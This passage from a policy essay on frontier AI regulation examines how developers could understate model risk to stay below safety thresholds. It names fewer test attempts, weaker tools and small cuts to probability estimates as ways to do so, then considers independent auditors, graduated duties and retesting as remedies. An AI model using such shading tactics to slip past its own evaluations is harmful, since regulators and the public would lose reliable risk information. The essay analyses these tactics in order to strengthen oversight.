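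Agencies can also avoid giving a number. In the 1980s the health department proposed requiring federally funded family-planning programs to be physically separate from abortion providers. Critics said the rule would cost enough to require a full analysis. The department replaced the fixed rule with a case-by-case test, then argued that the costs were too speculative for the analysis to be required. Mendelson and Wiener (2014), in *Responding to Agency Avoidance*, add that agencies might move decisions into other kinds of documents. The AI acts could easily encourage developers to be similarly vague, since no one can show that a developer lowered a probability it never stated.

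### How a developer could stay under its own line

Large developers set their own thresholds under the state acts, and these can have several tiers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act bill would also let developers identify their own thresholds, but the Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for their frameworks.

Small choices in testing can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Anterola and colleagues proposed a trigger that a model meets by succeeding once in a simulated attack on a company network. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 59% chance of failing every time in five attempts, 35% in ten and 0.5% in 50. A developer can therefore improve its odds of avoiding the trigger by running fewer tests, without publishing any false results. Giving the model less time or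 weaker tools would have a similar effect.

Estimates of harm are even easier to adjust. If an analyst multiplies five probabilities, one for each stage of an attack, and gets 1 in 1,000, lowering each probability by 30% reduces the result to about 1 in 6,000. Experts often disagree by more than 30% about a single stage, so each change would look reasonable on its own.

People can do all of this in good faith. A team with a release next week will naturally look harder for errors in an alarming result than in a reassuring one.

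Nobody has shown whether AI developers systematically do this. A bunching study needs hundreds of comparable cases, and there are only a few large developers, which release a few major models a year and measure them in different ways. In the biology trial described earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 multiplied people's scores by 1.97, just under Anthropic's threshold of 2. One such result can't show whether a developer manipulated the measurement, because honest measurements sometimes fall close to a threshold, but a hundred of them would suggest manipulation.

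*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, the media and customers. It compares fully public tests with tests that keep some of their contents secret. Secrecy brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most tests but widened the gap on a few. Dave and colleagues call the simulation a way to generate hypotheses, and it can't show how real companies behave when a law depends on the score.

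Better evidence may come from the state acts. California requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks. After several years, researchers could check whether developers tend to loosen a threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed it. They would learn more if developers also kept a record of every test they ran, including abandoned ones.

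### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An outside evaluator should make shading harder, unless the evaluator also benefits from it. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where each industrial plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually did.

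In a two-year experiment, researchers changed the audit system for some plants by assigning auditors at random, paying them a fixed fee from a common pool and having a second team repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. The auditors' reports became much more truthful, and Duflo and colleagues found that the plants then polluted less.

Many of the same audit firms worked under both systems, as the research network J-PAL notes, so differences in honesty between firms can't fully explain the difference in results. The plants got all the changes together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of changing who paid from the effect of the repeat measurements.

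This gives some support to Charlie Bullock's prediction, quoted by Hashim, that unlicensed evaluators under the Anthropic draft would "inevitably compete" by being undemanding. "Inevitably" may be too strong, since a developer might pay for a strict evaluator to reassure investors and big customers. But the Gujarat auditors had reputations to protect too, and their measurements were far easier to check than a forecast of catastrophe.

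Illinois prevents the most blatant deals by banning financial ties and pay based on results, and the lead auditor must sign the report and disclose conflicts of interest. But auditors will know that a developer can still hire someone more lenient the next year.

The FRONTIER bill goes further for the largest developers. To get a licence, their verifiers would have to demonstrate independence from the AI industry and report where their money comes from. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments, so verifiers would have less room to compete by offering less thorough ones. The separate yearly compliance audit, which also covers somewhat smaller developers, has no licensing requirement, so Bullock's worry applies there too.

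Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a body that audits the auditors. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that financial auditing already has one, under which senior auditors must wait a year before taking a senior financial job at a client. A waiting period would be more burdensome in AI safety, where few people have the skills and the developers employ many of them.

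Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Illinois could copy much of the Gujarat system. Large developers in Illinois will already pay a share of the state agency's administrative costs, so the legislature could add audit fees to that charge and let the agency choose the auditors. A second team could then repeat some of the tests to check whether a model fails at a task the developer says it can't do, though it couldn't check the probability of a catastrophe.

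### Duties that rise gradually

Legislators could also make the line less sharp to reduce the incentive to understate risk. Suppose a developer must spend $100 million on safeguards once it estimates the yearly chance of catastrophe to be at least 1 in 10,000. A developer whose honest estimate is 5% above that figure can save the whole $100 million by understating the risk slightly.

Now suppose that the duty begins at 1 in 100,000 and costs another $50 million for each tenfold increase in the estimate, up to $100 million at 1 in 1,000. Understating the same estimate by 5% saves only about $1 million, which is hardly worth the risk of getting caught.

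Some bunching remains even when duties increase gradually past a threshold. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024) studied a Chinese health-insurance scheme that stopped reimbursing outpatient costs above a yearly ceiling. Patients who exceeded the ceiling kept the reimbursements already paid but had to cover any further costs. Patients' spending bunched at 600 yuan in 2011 and at 800 yuan in 2012, when the ceiling rose to that amount. Spending under a second scheme with much higher ceilings did not bunch at either amount. Many patients in the first scheme may have stopped going to the doctor, so the bunching doesn't mean that anyone falsified a bill.

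For AI, the bigger limitation is that estimates can vary widely. Under the gradual schedule, a developer can still save $50 million by lowering its estimate by a factor of ten. An error that large is implausible in a death count, but two honest evaluators can differ by that much about an AI model. Gradual duties therefore work better when they depend on something an outsider can remeasure, such as the share of dangerous tasks a model completes.

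The FRONTIER bill's duties rise in stages with a developer's revenue and AI spending, not with the danger of its models. Stages based on money are easier to audit, but a company just below $1 billion in AI spending over three years might be tempted to label some of its AI costs as something else.

A less burdensome remedy is to scrutinize some cases just below the line. Since 1993, the White House has been able to review some rules with effects below $100 million, and Katzen credited that power with limiting avoidance. In 2016, the health-data regulator also began investigating more breaches that affected fewer than 500 people, according to the National Law Review's *Smaller HIPAA Breaches To Get More Attention by Office for Civil Rights* (2016). An AI agency could retest a few models each year that developers had placed just below their own thresholds. Developers would be less certain about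 when they would face scrutiny, but only for models already close to the line.
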